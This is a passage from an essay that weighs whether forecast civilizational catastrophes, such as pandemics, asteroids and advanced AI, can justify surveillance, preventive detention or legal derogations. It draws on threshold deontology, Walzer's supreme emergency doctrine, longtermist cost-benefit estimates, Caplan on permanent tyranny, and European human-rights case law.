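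This differs from adding up costs and benefits. If the threshold for killing an innocent person is 1,000 lives, nobody may kill one person to save 900, although 900 is far more than one. Lesser rights presumably have lower thresholds, so a month's detention should take less to justify than a killing.

The legal philosopher Larry Alexander objected in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000) that any particular threshold looks arbitrary. If the threshold is 1,000, an innocent person keeps her protection when 999 others are in danger but loses it when 1,000 are. A threshold deontologist can answer that many real boundaries are vague, such as the one between childhood and adulthood. The vagueness hardly affects the second premise, since the death of billions lies beyond any threshold that people seriously propose.

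Uncertainty is a harder problem for the theory. A measure that is sure to save a million people saves the same expected number of lives as one with a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a billion. But in 999 cases out of 1,000, the second measure violates people's rights and saves nobody. Someone who accepts the first measure can reasonably reject the second, and measures against civilizational risk are nearly always of the second kind. A threshold theory therefore needs a minimum probability for the disaster as well as a minimum size.

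### Supreme emergency and the bombing of German cities

The political theorist Michael Walzer made the best-known argument that extreme stakes can justify suspending rights. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer (1977) defends the rule that armies may never deliberately attack civilians, but allows an exception for what Winston Churchill called a "supreme emergency". Defeat must threaten something like mass enslavement or massacre, not just the ordinary losses of war. The danger must also be close, and there must be no other way to win.

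Walzer's test case is the British bombing of German cities. In June 1940 the Royal Air Force's orders forbade indiscriminate bombing. In November, after the German raid on Coventry, new orders told bomber crews simply to aim at the center of a city, and by early 1942 they had to aim at built-up areas rather than docks or factories. Over the whole war the raids killed some 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians. Walzer thinks Britain could defend this policy until the summer of 1942, while Hitler's armies were winning everywhere and Britain had no other means of attacking Germany. He describes the decision as a wager of a "determinate crime" against an "immeasurable evil". He thinks the justification was gone once the Soviet Union and the United States had changed the odds. The raids went on until the spring of 1945, and most of the victims died after the emergency had passed.

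On Walzer's view, an emergency overrides rights without canceling them. Leaders who order the bombing of civilians in such an emergency still commit a crime, even if they were right to order it. If the same holds for detention, a government that jailed innocent people to stop a plague would owe them compensation and an admission that it had wronged them.

The history fits Walzer's two conditions less well than he suggests. Hitler postponed the invasion of Britain indefinitely in September 1940, two months before the order to aim at city centers, although Britain could still have lost the war at sea. The bombers were also not very effective at the time. A British study in 1941 found that about a third of the attacking aircraft never attacked their target, and that only a third of the rest, or about two in nine of the total, dropped their bombs within five miles of it. The bombers became able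 to destroy whole cities only after the emergency was over, so the bombing could do little to end it.

Alex Bellamy's *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war* (2004) argues that Britain never had to choose between bombing civilians and accepting destruction. Hugh Trenchard, the air force's first head, had favored attacking the enemy's population since the First World War. The service neglected other strategies, such as an officer's proposal in the 1930s to attack an enemy army's supply lines. Its leaders had few alternatives to offer in 1940 largely because of their own earlier decisions. Bellamy adds that German production in July 1944 was more than three times that of February 1942, despite the bombing. This is weaker evidence than he thinks, because production might have risen even faster without the raids.

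His point about preparation is stronger, and it also applies to other dangers. Suppose a government spends twenty years building a camera network and never builds a vaccine factory. When a new virus appears, its ministers will truthfully say that surveillance is their only tool.

Bellamy also fears that anyone could use the excuse. Serbs in the 1990s could have claimed that defeat in Bosnia would mean massacre and expulsion for their people, and that they therefore had to override their neighbors' rights. He finds the claim implausible, but thinks Walzer's doctrine lets them make it. In *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron considers whether a society's enemies could use the doctrine too. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"*, defends the exemption as "tightly cabined". Walzer does state narrow conditions, but the leaders who decide whether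 they are met are often frightened and may already have a plan they want to carry out.

A danger to civilization easily satisfies the first of Walzer's conditions, but the second is much harder to satisfy when people know of the danger mainly from forecasts. Surveillance and detention are far less terrible than burning a city, so their threshold should be lower. However, the bombing could end with the war, while Bostrom's monitoring system might be permanent, and a permanent arrangement cannot be justified as an exception for crises.

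### What future generations add

The stakes considered so far are the lives of people alive today, but many longtermists also count everyone who would never be born if humanity died out. A measure that cuts the risk of extinction by one in a million saves, on average, about 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people. If the future would otherwise hold a hundred trillion people, the same measure saves a hundred million on average, and even a cut of one in a billion saves 100,000.

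If a threshold theorist multiplies small probabilities by the number of people who might ever live, the threshold no longer protects anyone. Almost any policy might change the risk of extinction by one in a billion, so almost any violation of rights might qualify. To avoid this, she can refuse to count people who may never exist or insist that small probabilities can't justify violating rights. Walzer's requirement that the danger be close has a similar effect to the second option.

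In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley want governments to do much more about extreme risks, but they reject the longtermist argument as a basis for policy because it "overshoots". If losing future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, then even a minuscule reduction in existential risk is worth extreme sacrifices by people alive now. A government that accepted this might pay researchers large salaries to work on something else, or build sealed colonies whose residents could never leave, and it might cut pensions, medical care and parks to fund these measures. No democratic government could adopt and sustain such a program, because most of its citizens would stop supporting it.

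Their examples are mostly about money and slower technological progress, but the longtermist premise does not limit the sacrifice to money. If it can justify taking away people's pensions for a tiny reduction in risk, it can presumably justify taking away their privacy too.

Shulman and Thornley show that a much more ordinary argument already supports a great deal of prevention. American agencies routinely put a dollar value on reducing the risk of death, based on what people will pay for their own safety. The calculation goes as follows:

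- A package of measures for the coming decade would cost less than $400 billion. It includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, a network that looks for new pathogens in wastewater, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety.
- They think the package would cut the chance of a global catastrophe, which they define as one that kills at least 5 billion people, by at least 0.1 percentage points.
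- With fewer than 9 billion people alive, each American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least five in nine. So the package saves about 181,500 American lives on average.
- At $7 million per life, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the benefit arrives only after ten years and loses 7 percent of its value each year, it is still worth $646 billion today.

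About 80 percent of that benefit goes to Americans who are already alive, so the package pays for itself even if future generations are given no weight. The weakest part of the argument is the 0.1-point figure, which Shulman and Thornley support with little more than their judgment that it is conservative. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate.

None of these measures suspends anyone's rights. They also think that governments would fund most of the best protections this way, and that the extra spending a longtermist wants would add little, partly because protections overlap. Suppose there is a 1 percent risk of catastrophe from an engineered pathogen, and two measures that would each halve it. The first removes half a percentage point, but the second removes only a quarter of a point, because less risk remains. Likewise, a government that has already taken the cheap and harmless precautions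 should credit universal monitoring only with the reduction it makes in the remaining risk.

Cost-benefit analysis doesn't protect rights by itself, however. At Bostrom's supposed price of $140 per person per year, monitoring 330 million Americans for ten years would cost $462 billion. If it cut the risk by 0.1 points, an analyst who counted only the equipment and the lives saved would approve it with $184 billion to spare, or about $56 per American per year. The verdict therefore depends on how much people would want to be paid to wear a camera around their necks, and most would surely want more than $56. If monitoring cut the risk by 0.5 points, the surplus would be about $840 per person per year, and the result would be less obvious. Someone who believes in a right to privacy will object to naming any price.

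The fact that voters would reject a sacrifice today does not show that it is wrong. Shulman and Thornley report a survey in which 23 percent of people judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50 percent when the researchers prompted people to think about long-term consequences, and to 77 percent when they also asked people to suppose that future life would be much better. Public opinion on these questions can evidently change, and a frightening event might change it more than a survey question does. Shulman and Thornley offer a good account of what a democracy can sustain and a moral reason to respect fellow citizens' preferences, but they leave open what a government should do if the citizens are wrong.

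### Whose liberty, and whose safety

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many people called for a new balance between liberty and security. Waldron's *Security and Liberty: The Image of Balance* (2003) examines this image. The word "balance" suggests that everyone gives up a little liberty and becomes a little safer. In practice, the majority often gains safety by taking liberty from a minority, and it considers this reasonable because its members don't expect to lose their own.

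This objection applies only partly to dangers that threaten civilization. A biologist in preventive detention would probably die in the same pandemic as everyone else, so he too gains something if the policy works. Universal surveillance also applies to everybody, at least in principle. But somebody has to decide whom to question and arrest. Because officials would be working from unreliable signs, the innocent people held under a detention policy like the one Bostrom mentions would probably be disproportionately foreigners, members of unpopular religions and people with a history of mental illness.

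Suppose the government could gain the same amount of safety by detaining either 1,000 foreign-born biologists or 1,000 citizens chosen at random. Someone who supports the first policy but is horrified by the second is treating some people's liberty as less important, rather than weighing liberty against safety.

Waldron also doubts that giving up liberty always makes people safer. The loss of liberty is immediate and certain, while the gain in safety is only a prediction. Frightened people want their government to do something, and a harsh measure can satisfy that wish without preventing any attacks. It also gives the state more power, so a citizen may be slightly safer from terrorists but less safe from the police. Weighing liberty against security on a scale leaves out this loss of security against the government.

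Large stakes don't help justify a measure that has no effect, since a hundred trillion lives multiplied by a risk reduction of zero is still zero. A tiny, unproven benefit isn't enough either, even with so many lives at stake, because the measure may just as easily do a tiny, unproven harm. Heavy surveillance of laboratories, for instance, might make scientists less willing to tell the authorities about a colleague who worried them.

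### Tyranny as a catastrophe on the same scale

People who argue from the stakes usually weigh a catastrophe against a loss of privacy or a period in jail. But if an emergency measure could also lead to permanent tyranny, there is a possible catastrophe on both sides of the comparison. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) counts an "unrecoverable dystopia" as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction and the unrecoverable collapse of civilization. In such a dystopia, civilization survives but is locked into a terrible form with little or no value.

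According to the EA Forum, Ord divides these dystopias by whether none, some or most of the people living in them want them. George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* belongs to the second type, in which some people impose the system on the rest. If frightened voters welcomed a surveillance state and their grandchildren never knew anything else, it might belong to the third type. Such a state could be the hardest to escape because hardly anyone would try to.

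No totalitarian state has lasted long. The economist Bryan Caplan argues in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), that this was partly luck. Only military defeat removed the Nazis. Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died, and their governments were most secure when conditions were worst. Their systems softened because later leaders were unwilling to continue them, and Caplan thinks this was largely because those leaders could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A totalitarian state could hide the comparison by cutting itself off, but it would then fall behind its rivals. A totalitarian world government would face neither problem, because there would be no other countries.

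Caplan estimates a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. His estimate falls to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries doesn't decrease, and rises to 25 percent if that number falls to one. He admits that these figures are guesses. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* considers perpetual totalitarianism much less likely than the merely long-lasting kind, but *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that values and institutions might become fixed this century in ways that shape civilization indefinitely.

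Caplan worries less about surveillance cameras than about technology that could read minds or a drug that let a dictator live forever. Better cameras would help a regime find dissidents, but twentieth-century regimes managed that well enough without them. He thinks the real danger to such a regime comes from secret doubters who rise to the top of the ruling party. If he is right, surveillance within many separate countries is much less likely to lead to permanent tyranny than a world authority that makes every country adopt it. Bostrom's argument may require both the surveillance and the authority. 80,000 Hours similarly warns that international monitoring and enforcement could centralize power that totalitarians might then capture.

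A tyranny might also fail to provide the safety that justified it. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, partly because people in such systems are afraid to report bad news. Caplan grants that totalitarian governments are good at tasks they can accomplish by brute force, such as Stalin's atomic bomb project. But early warning of a laboratory accident depends on someone being willing to tell a superior that something has gone wrong.

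Caplan most fears that exaggerated worries about doomsday will become the reason for a world government that then turns totalitarian. But he concedes that if humanity is doomed without decisive action, a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil. The choice therefore depends largely on how large the other dangers are. In a post for Econlib (2008), he wrote that nuclear war was the only threat in the book that gave him pause, and that nobody should lose sleep over his own chapter. Someone who takes engineered pandemics or AI more seriously could accept everything he says about tyranny and still reach a different conclusion.

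### The break-even calculation

The risks of catastrophe and of permanent tyranny can be weighed in one calculation. If a measure would halve a 10 percent risk of civilizational catastrophe, it removes 5 percentage points of risk. If permanent tyranny would be as bad as the catastrophe, the measure breaks even when it raises the chance of tyranny by 5 points. If tyranny would be half as bad, the measure breaks even at 10 points. In general, if a measure removes a share *s* of a risk *r*, and tyranny is *w* times as bad as the catastrophe, the break-even increase in the chance of tyranny is *r* × *s* ÷ *w*.

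| Risk without the measure | Points removed by halving it | Break-even if tyranny is half as bad | Break-even if equally bad | Break-even if twice as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 10 points | 5 points | 2.5 points |
| 1% | 0.5 | 1 point | 0.5 points | 0.25 points |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 0.1 points | 0.05 points | 0.025 points |

If a measure halves a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, a half-point increase in the chance of an equally bad tyranny cancels the whole benefit. A measure that looks prudent against a likely catastrophe can therefore be reckless against an unlikely one, even if it reduces both risks by the same proportion.

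These figures overstate the case for the measure. They leave out the harm it would certainly do, such as watching everybody and jailing some innocent people, and they give rights no special weight. A threshold deontologist wouldn't override a right merely to break even. If she required the expected benefit to be ten times the expected harm, then at a 10 percent risk she would tolerate only half a percentage point of added risk of tyranny. Using milder measures first would also lower the limit. If vaccines and laboratory controls had already cut the risk from 10 to 5 percent, surveillance that halved the remaining risk would remove 2.5 points, so it would break even at 2.5 points of added risk of tyranny.

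Future generations matter to both the case for surveillance and the case against it. Humanity would very probably recover from a catastrophe that only just met Bostrom's threshold for devastation, whereas a permanent tyranny would never end. A longtermist should therefore regard the tyranny as much worse than most of the catastrophes that surveillance would prevent, even though longtermists might seem the natural supporters of drastic measures. If the tyranny were five times as bad, a measure that halved a 10 percent risk of catastrophe would break even if it raised the risk of tyranny by 1 percentage point. The long future adds as much to the case for the measure as to the case against it only when the catastrophe would also be permanent, as extinction would.

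Caplan's numbers allow a rough test of the most ambitious proposal, a world government with the power to police everyone. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent per century, that the world government would halve it, and that tyranny would be equally bad. The world government would remove 5 points of risk over one century and 25 points over the thousand years that Caplan's estimates cover, because a 10 percent risk per century accumulates to 65 percent and a 5 percent risk to 40 percent. Caplan's estimate of the chance of tyranny over that period is 24.9 points higher if the number of countries falls to one than if it holds steady, so the benefit and the harm are almost equal. If the risk of catastrophe were 1 percent per century, the world government would remove fewer than 5 points in a thousand years, and the harm would far outweigh the benefit.

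The near tie is a coincidence and should not be the basis for a policy. Caplan's figures are guesses about what he would expect in different circumstances, which may differ from what a particular world government would cause. But the test shows that the answer can depend on the period considered, which is easy to overlook.

### When nobody can estimate the probabilities

No catastrophe has ever killed 5 billion people, and no permanent world tyranny has ever existed, so no one can estimate the probability of either from past frequency. Shulman and Thornley rely instead on near misses, statistical models, trends and other people's judgments, and they admit that the estimates for AI are the most speculative. They also note that in one survey, machine-learning researchers' answers changed implausibly with small changes in the wording of the questions.

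Suppose an analyst can say only that the risk of catastrophe is between 0.1 and 10 percent, and that a measure to halve it would add between 0.1 and 5 percentage points to the chance of an equally bad tyranny. At best, the measure reduces the total risk by 4.9 points. At worst, it increases the total by 4.95 points. The analyst therefore can't tell whether the measure makes the world safer or more dangerous.

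The usual advice to avoid the worst outcome doesn't settle the question either, because a government risks a terrible outcome whether it acts or not. Defenders of drastic measures sometimes rightly point out that inaction is also a choice, and that it leaves billions of people exposed. But a government that is about to lock up people who have done nothing owes them a better reason than that the policy might do more good than harm, and it should uphold their rights when the uncertainty is this deep.

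The calculation remains useful for comparing measures. Requiring companies to screen orders for dangerous DNA adds almost nothing to the chance of tyranny, so a government doesn't need a precise estimate of pandemic risk to see that screening is worthwhile. It needs precise estimates only for measures that are dangerous in themselves, and those are the measures people most often defend by pointing to the size of the stakes.

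Bostrom replies to the fear of tyranny that a careful system built in calm may prevent a worse one from being built in a panic. If he is right, there is no trade-off, because the careful system lowers the chance of tyranny. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that some disaster will drive a government to build a crude system in a hurry, and a 20 percent chance that such a system would become tyrannical, which makes the overall chance of tyranny 8 percent. If a careful system carried only a 5 percent chance of tyranny and ensured that nobody built the crude one, it would be safer by 3 percentage points. If the chance of the disaster were only 10 percent, the careful system would be more dangerous by 3 points. The two risks are equal when the chance of the disaster is 25 percent.

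The reply is right to compare the careful system with what would otherwise happen, rather than with a world in which nobody ever panics. But it holds only if the careful system would take the place of the crude one. A frightened government that already has cameras everywhere may remove the safeguards, which is faster than building a network from nothing. If the disaster gave the careful system a further 10 percent chance of turning into a tyranny, then at a 40 percent chance of disaster its total risk would be about 9 percent, and its advantage would be gone.

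A government could get part of the benefit of preventive surveillance without installing cameras. In a calm period, it can write the rules for a crisis, including who may authorize searches and when that authority expires, so that frightened officials don't have to make them up.

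## Whether a forecast danger can count as an emergency

More than 170 states have joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty of 1966. Article 4 lets a government derogate, or formally suspend some of its human-rights obligations, during a public emergency. Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives European governments a similar power. But most of the dangers that might devastate civilization are still forecasts, and neither treaty specifies whether a forecast danger counts as an emergency.

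### The legal test

Both treaties require an emergency that threatens "the life of the nation" and allow only measures the situation strictly requires. The Covenant adds that the government must proclaim the emergency officially and must not discriminate solely on grounds such as race, religion or social origin.

The standard definition of a public emergency comes from *Lawless v. Ireland (No. 3)*, a 1961 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights. Irish authorities had held G. R. Lawless, whom they suspected of working with the IRA, for five months in 1957 without bringing him before a judge. The court defined a public emergency as an exceptional crisis that affects the whole population and threatens the organized life of the community. It ruled against Lawless and agreed that Ireland faced such a crisis, even though public institutions were still working more or less normally. A secret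 army was operating from Irish territory, its attacks had been increasing since the previous autumn, and it had just carried out a deadly ambush across the border. The criminal courts couldn't cope, partly because people were too frightened to give evidence.

In 1969 the European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined complaints before the court did, drew up a fuller test. Four governments had complained about the colonels who had seized power in Greece two years earlier. The commission held that an emergency must meet four criteria:

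- It is actual or imminent.
- It affects the whole nation.
- It threatens the continuance of organized life.
- It is exceptional, in that the ordinary restrictions allowed for public safety, health and order are plainly inadequate.

The commission found that Greece had no such emergency. Later judges relaxed the second criterion, so a crisis in one region, such as Northern Ireland, can now be enough, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023).

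Even a genuine emergency doesn't justify every measure. Judges ask whether ordinary law would have been enough, whether the measure is proportionate, whether it has safeguards against abuse, and whether the need for it is regularly reviewed. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001) advises that in a natural catastrophe or a major industrial accident, governments can generally manage with the limits on movement and assembly that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights already permits.

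The United Nations' *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation of Provisions* (1984), guidelines drafted by legal experts, are stricter about forecasts. Each measure must address an "actual, clear, present, or imminent danger", and a government may not impose one "merely because of an apprehension of potential danger." Read literally, this rules out derogation for almost all the dangers to civilization that people now worry about. The principles aren't binding, however, and European judges have been more flexible.

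Both treaties forbid governments to suspend the right to life (with an exception in the European Convention for lawful acts of war) or the bans on torture, slavery and punishment under retroactive laws. The Covenant also forbids them to suspend freedom of thought, conscience and religion. The Siracusa Principles specify that these rights hold even when a government claims that it must violate them to preserve the nation. The law is therefore absolutist about torture but closer to a threshold theory about detention without charge.

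Many drastic measures wouldn't need a derogation. The treaties allow governments to limit privacy in normal times if the limits are lawful and proportionate, and the European Convention expressly permits detention to stop the spread of infectious disease. Locking up people who might commit a crime is harder to do without one, because the Convention lists the only permissible grounds for detention and the Strasbourg court has refused to add to them by weighing a suspect's liberty against the public's safety. A European government that wants preventive detention on the scale Bostrom describes would have to show that there is an emergency.

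### Whether a state must wait for disaster

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the British government wanted to detain foreigners whom it suspected of terrorism but could not deport because they might face torture at home. Parliament passed the necessary law in two weeks, and the government derogated from the right to liberty. Ministers said at the time that they had no intelligence of a specific threat to Britain. They went on to detain sixteen people without charge, and did not have to show that their suspicions were probably true.

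Eleven of the detainees challenged the policy, and the dispute ended in the European Court of Human Rights' *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009). The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled first, in December 2004, and eight of its nine judges accepted that there was an emergency. Lord Hope reasoned that the threat of attack was enough to count as an emergency, although no attack was yet imminent. He distinguished this from the graver emergency that would begin when an attack was about to happen. He added that this moment might pass unrecognized, since terrorists were likely to strike without warning.

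Lord Hoffmann dissented. He agreed that terrorists might well kill many people but did not think they could destroy Britain's institutions or end its existence as a civil community. He thought the real threat to the life of the nation came "not from terrorism but from laws such as these."

The Strasbourg judges agreed with the majority. They held that a danger must be imminent, but that a state does not have "to wait for disaster to strike" before it acts. They assessed the danger mainly on what the government knew in 2001, though they noted that the London bombings of July 2005 had shown it was very real. They also declined to require that an emergency be temporary. The crisis in Northern Ireland had lasted many years, and Parliament had reviewed the new detention power every year.

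Most of the detainees still won, because the measure was poorly suited to the danger. It applied only to foreigners, although more than a thousand people from Britain had reportedly attended training camps in Afghanistan and British citizens were heavily involved in the terrorist networks. It also let detainees leave for any country that would take them. Two went to Morocco and France, where a real terrorist could have continued plotting. A third had gone home on bail with an electronic tag, no computer or mobile phone, and a short list of approved visitors. Lord Bingham found it hard to see why such conditions would not be enough. But most of the detainees remained in custody until March 2005, because the Lords had no power to strike down the statute itself.

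The judgment gives only limited support to governments that want to act on a forecast. Al-Qaeda had just killed nearly 3,000 people, and intelligence linked it to people in Britain. The judges were unsure when and where it would strike, but they were sure that it existed and wanted to. With a future pathogen or an AI system that nobody has built, those basic facts are also in doubt.

The case also shows how far European judges will defer to a government on whether there is an emergency. They called it "striking" that Britain was the only Convention state to derogate over al-Qaeda, but accepted its assessment. The court rarely rejects such an assessment, though it did in 2021, when it ruled that Armenia had not shown that demonstrations after an election threatened the life of the nation. *Short Cuts*, in the London Review of Books, is therefore not quite right to say that the court has never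 questioned one. Judges usually restrain a government more by examining its measures than by questioning whether there is an emergency.

### A prevented disaster leaves no evidence

Judges can examine a forecast before anything has happened, but, as Slate (2023) points out in *Crisis Government's Legitimacy Paradox*, political theorists have mostly relied on judgment afterward. In the usual account, a leader breaks the rules to stop a danger that people can see, and they later approve because they lived through it. If a government acts on a forecast and prevents the disaster, nobody experiences the emergency that was supposed to justify the action, so people don't have that reason to approve of it.

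Slate looks for an answer in the Talmud, whose rabbis discussed how to prevent a civilizational catastrophe. He proposes a theory under which governments can legitimately act on foresight instead of waiting for approval in hindsight.

The year-2000 computer bug is a useful test of the paradox. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many computers could treat 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies worldwide spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the experts had exaggerated. Skeptics noted that Italy and Russia had done much less and also had few problems. Defenders of the repairs answered that those countries relied less on computers and had benefited from software that companies elsewhere had already fixed.

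Engineers could prove that the Y2K bug was real before the date arrived by setting a computer's clock forward and watching it fail. Repairs also missed a few faults. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of more than 150 pregnant women and so gave them the wrong odds of having a baby with Down syndrome. Failed tests, near misses and comparisons with places that took no precautions can all show that a government was right to act against a disaster that never came. The repairs also needed less justification than a detention policy would, because they cost money but suspended nobody's rights.

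Governments that were wrong about a danger benefit from the same paradox. Suppose people think a danger is equally likely to be real or imaginary, and that if it is real, it has a 30 percent chance of causing disaster each year. If the government does nothing and ten years pass without disaster, the probability that the danger was real falls from 50 percent to about 3 percent. If the government instead imposes a measure certain to prevent disaster, the probability stays at 50 percent, because the ten years would have passed quietly either way. If the measure only halves the yearly risk, the probability falls to about 16 percent.

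The more effective a government believes its surveillance is, the less it can learn from the absence of attacks about whether it ever needed the surveillance. It would have to decide in advance what other evidence would persuade it to stop, such as repeated failures by expert teams to produce the feared weapon under controlled conditions.

### Naming an existential threat

If events can't show whether a forecast was right, a lot depends on who persuades the public beforehand. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed securitization theory, which treats calling something a security problem as a political act with consequences of its own. In their account, a leader declares that something valuable, usually the state, faces a threat to its survival. If the audience accepts this, it will also accept measures that normal politics would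 rule out.

The theory describes how such claims work, whether or not they are true. A minister can win emergency powers by warning persuasively of an imaginary threat, and a scientist may fail to convince anyone of a real one. Sanders's speech was at most half of such a move, because he asked only for an ordinary statute.

In 2020 Nathan Sears, a scholar of international relations, used the theory to argue for what he called "existential security". National security protects states and human security protects individuals, but he thought neither was designed for threats to humanity's survival. He wanted political leaders to treat these threats as urgently as they already treat national defense. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) credit Sears with thinking the matter through more carefully than earlier writers on existential risk, but they see three dangers in his proposal.

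Hobson and Corry question who would speak for humanity. They point out that people have committed much violence in the name of civilization, often against those they considered less than fully human, and they fear that a few powerful states would present their own interests as everybody's. They also doubt that the habits of national security can simply be extended to the whole planet. Those habits developed in sovereign states that defined themselves against enemies, and applying them globally might introduce the idea of a world state without anybody arguing for it.

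Hobson and Corry's best point is the difference between a threat and a risk. A threat is direct and looming, like an army at the border, and it ends when somebody defeats the army. A risk is only a possibility of future harm, and there is always another one. If governments treat risks as they have treated threats, their security measures have no natural stopping point. They cite Bostrom's surveillance proposal as the most dramatic example so far. The Siracusa experts drew much the same line when they ruled out measures based on an apprehension of potential danger.

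The commentary is short, however, and describes what might go wrong without showing how often it does. Mild language can also do harm, because officials who avoid alarming words about a real danger may get too little money to deal with it. Hobson and Corry themselves accept that treating distant risks as security matters could improve preparedness.

### An asteroid, a pathogen and advanced AI

The table applies the four criteria from the Greek case to three forecast dangers. It adds a fifth criterion, a foreseeable end to the emergency, which the UN committee considers essential but the Strasbourg court does not.

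| | Asteroid due in 20 years | Unidentified future pathogen | Advanced AI on disputed timelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual or imminent? | Not for most of that time | No | Depends on the forecast |
| Affects the whole nation? | Yes | Yes, if it spreads | Yes, if people lose control of it |
| Threatens organized life? | Yes | Yes, if deadly enough | Yes, if people lose control of it |
| Ordinary measures plainly inadequate? | No, unless deflection fails | Not before an outbreak | Not while a legislature can pass a ban |
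| Foreseeable end? | Yes | No | None that anyone can date |

Suppose astronomers announce that an asteroid two kilometers wide will hit the Earth in twenty years. Even with a very reliable forecast, the danger would not count as an emergency, because legislatures could provide for a deflection mission by ordinary law. In 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it, and no government had to declare an emergency first. The case for emergency powers would become serious only if deflection failed and governments had to evacuate whole regions and ration food.

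Forecasts can also change quickly, which is a practical reason not to suspend rights early. In February 2025 astronomers gave a much smaller asteroid a 3 percent chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. About a week later, further observations had all but ruled out an impact.

In *Weathering the Storm*, a master's thesis on crises that don't end, Le Moine (2025) argues that calling something a crisis implies that action can still help. If an asteroid were certain to kill everyone whatever anybody did, he would call it an apocalypse, not a crisis. A court would reach a similar conclusion on different grounds, since a situation cannot strictly require a measure that does no good.

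The danger from the unidentified pathogen is not imminent, because the government has only the general knowledge that a group with a deadly virus might exist. The Strasbourg judges reasoned that al-Qaeda might attack at any moment without warning, and a terrorist might release a pathogen the same way. But in the al-Qaeda case, the British government had evidence of a particular organization with the will and the means to attack. If the police learned that a certain group had grown a deadly virus, the danger would be imminent that day.

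A pathogen that has begun to spread is much easier to classify as an emergency. In April 2020, on the law blog Strasbourg Observers, Alan Greene urged European states to derogate to deal with the coronavirus. Some did, including Romania, which suspended freedom of movement. When a Romanian complained that the lockdown had deprived him of his liberty, the Strasbourg court held that the right he relied on did not apply, so it never had to consider the derogation. Emergency law can therefore accommodate a pandemic once it has started, but it is of little use for surveillance that has to be in place beforehand, as Bostrom's would.

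Advanced AI is the hardest case, because experts disagree by decades about when people might lose control of it, and some doubt that this will ever happen. A danger one or two years away is arguably as imminent as the attacks that Britain feared in 2001, but one fifty years away is the kind of potential danger that the Siracusa experts excluded. A European government that chose the shorter forecast in good faith would probably persuade the Strasbourg judges that there was an emergency, since they give national authorities wide discretion on this question. Disagreement among experts wouldn't necessarily defeat the government's case, and campaigners who think the chance to restrain AI is closing would add that experts may agree too late.

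But a derogation would add little to what a government can already do about AI. Neither treaty contains a right to train an AI model. A company might invoke its property rights or freedom of expression, but governments may limit both in normal times. Detaining AI researchers without charge would need a derogation, but the detention could not be strictly necessary while the government could shut down the data centers instead.

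### An emergency that lasts for decades

The UN committee says that derogations must be "of an exceptional and temporary nature" and that a government that derogates must make returning to normal its main objective. This assumes there is a normal state to return to, which may not be true once a dangerous technology exists.

Le Moine calls a crisis with no identifiable end a protracted crisis. A government can end some crises, by repelling an invasion or putting out a forest fire. A protracted crisis is more like HIV, which doctors can control but not cure, so treatment must continue and managing the danger has to become part of normal life. Not every long danger fits this description, because an asteroid eventually hits or misses, and researchers might one day find a reliable way to control advanced AI. But while a government can't say when such a danger will end, it is in much the same position.

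The Strasbourg court's tolerance of long emergencies makes the problem worse. It accepted in 1978, 1993 and 2001 that there was an emergency in Northern Ireland. *Derogations from the European Convention on Human Rights*, an article on how states have used Article 15, argues that they misuse it for long, entrenched emergencies. The Venice Commission, a body of legal experts that advises European governments, also thinks emergencies should be temporary. The court does apply the test of necessity more strictly as a crisis loses intensity. That helps after an attempted coup, when the danger visibly recedes, but the risk of an engineered pandemic may increase for decades without anyone seeing it change.

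Long emergencies also give officials time to find new uses for their powers. *Article 15*, the European Court of Human Rights' online guide to recent rulings, describes a French case about emergency legislation that followed terrorist attacks. The authorities used the legislation to impose home curfews on people they suspected of taking part in violence during an international climate summit.

Regular votes on renewal are the usual safeguard, but they work badly against a danger that lasts fifty years. If the legislature seriously considers the matter each year and has a 95 percent chance of renewing the power, the power has only about an 8 percent chance of surviving all fifty votes. Even at 99 percent, it has about a 61 percent chance. So either the power will probably lapse while the danger continues, or the legislature will renew it so automatically that the votes don't act as a check.

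For a danger with no end in sight, a government should therefore ask for a permanent law and defend it as permanent. Such a law is harder to pass because ministers can't reassure the public that it will soon expire. Courts will judge it by the standards of normal times, which can allow laboratory inspections, rules for data centers and bans on particular weapons. Detaining people who have done nothing is the measure that most needs an emergency to justify it, and those standards leave very little room for it.

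## Who may declare an emergency, and what limits them

Courts usually accept a government's claim that there is an emergency, so it matters a great deal who may declare one and who may end it. Political theorists have disagreed about this since the Roman Republic. Their answers are easiest to compare when applied to the same case.

Suppose a democracy's security service has secret evidence that someone will release a laboratory-made virus from one of forty biology laboratories in the country within 72 hours. Scientists think the virus could spread worldwide and kill billions of people. The service trusts its source but could be wrong, and it doesn't know which laboratory or scientist to look for. Ministers want to search all forty laboratories and hold their 600 staff for three days. They have no legal power to do so, because the police need grounds to suspect a particular place or person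 and no emergency statute applies.

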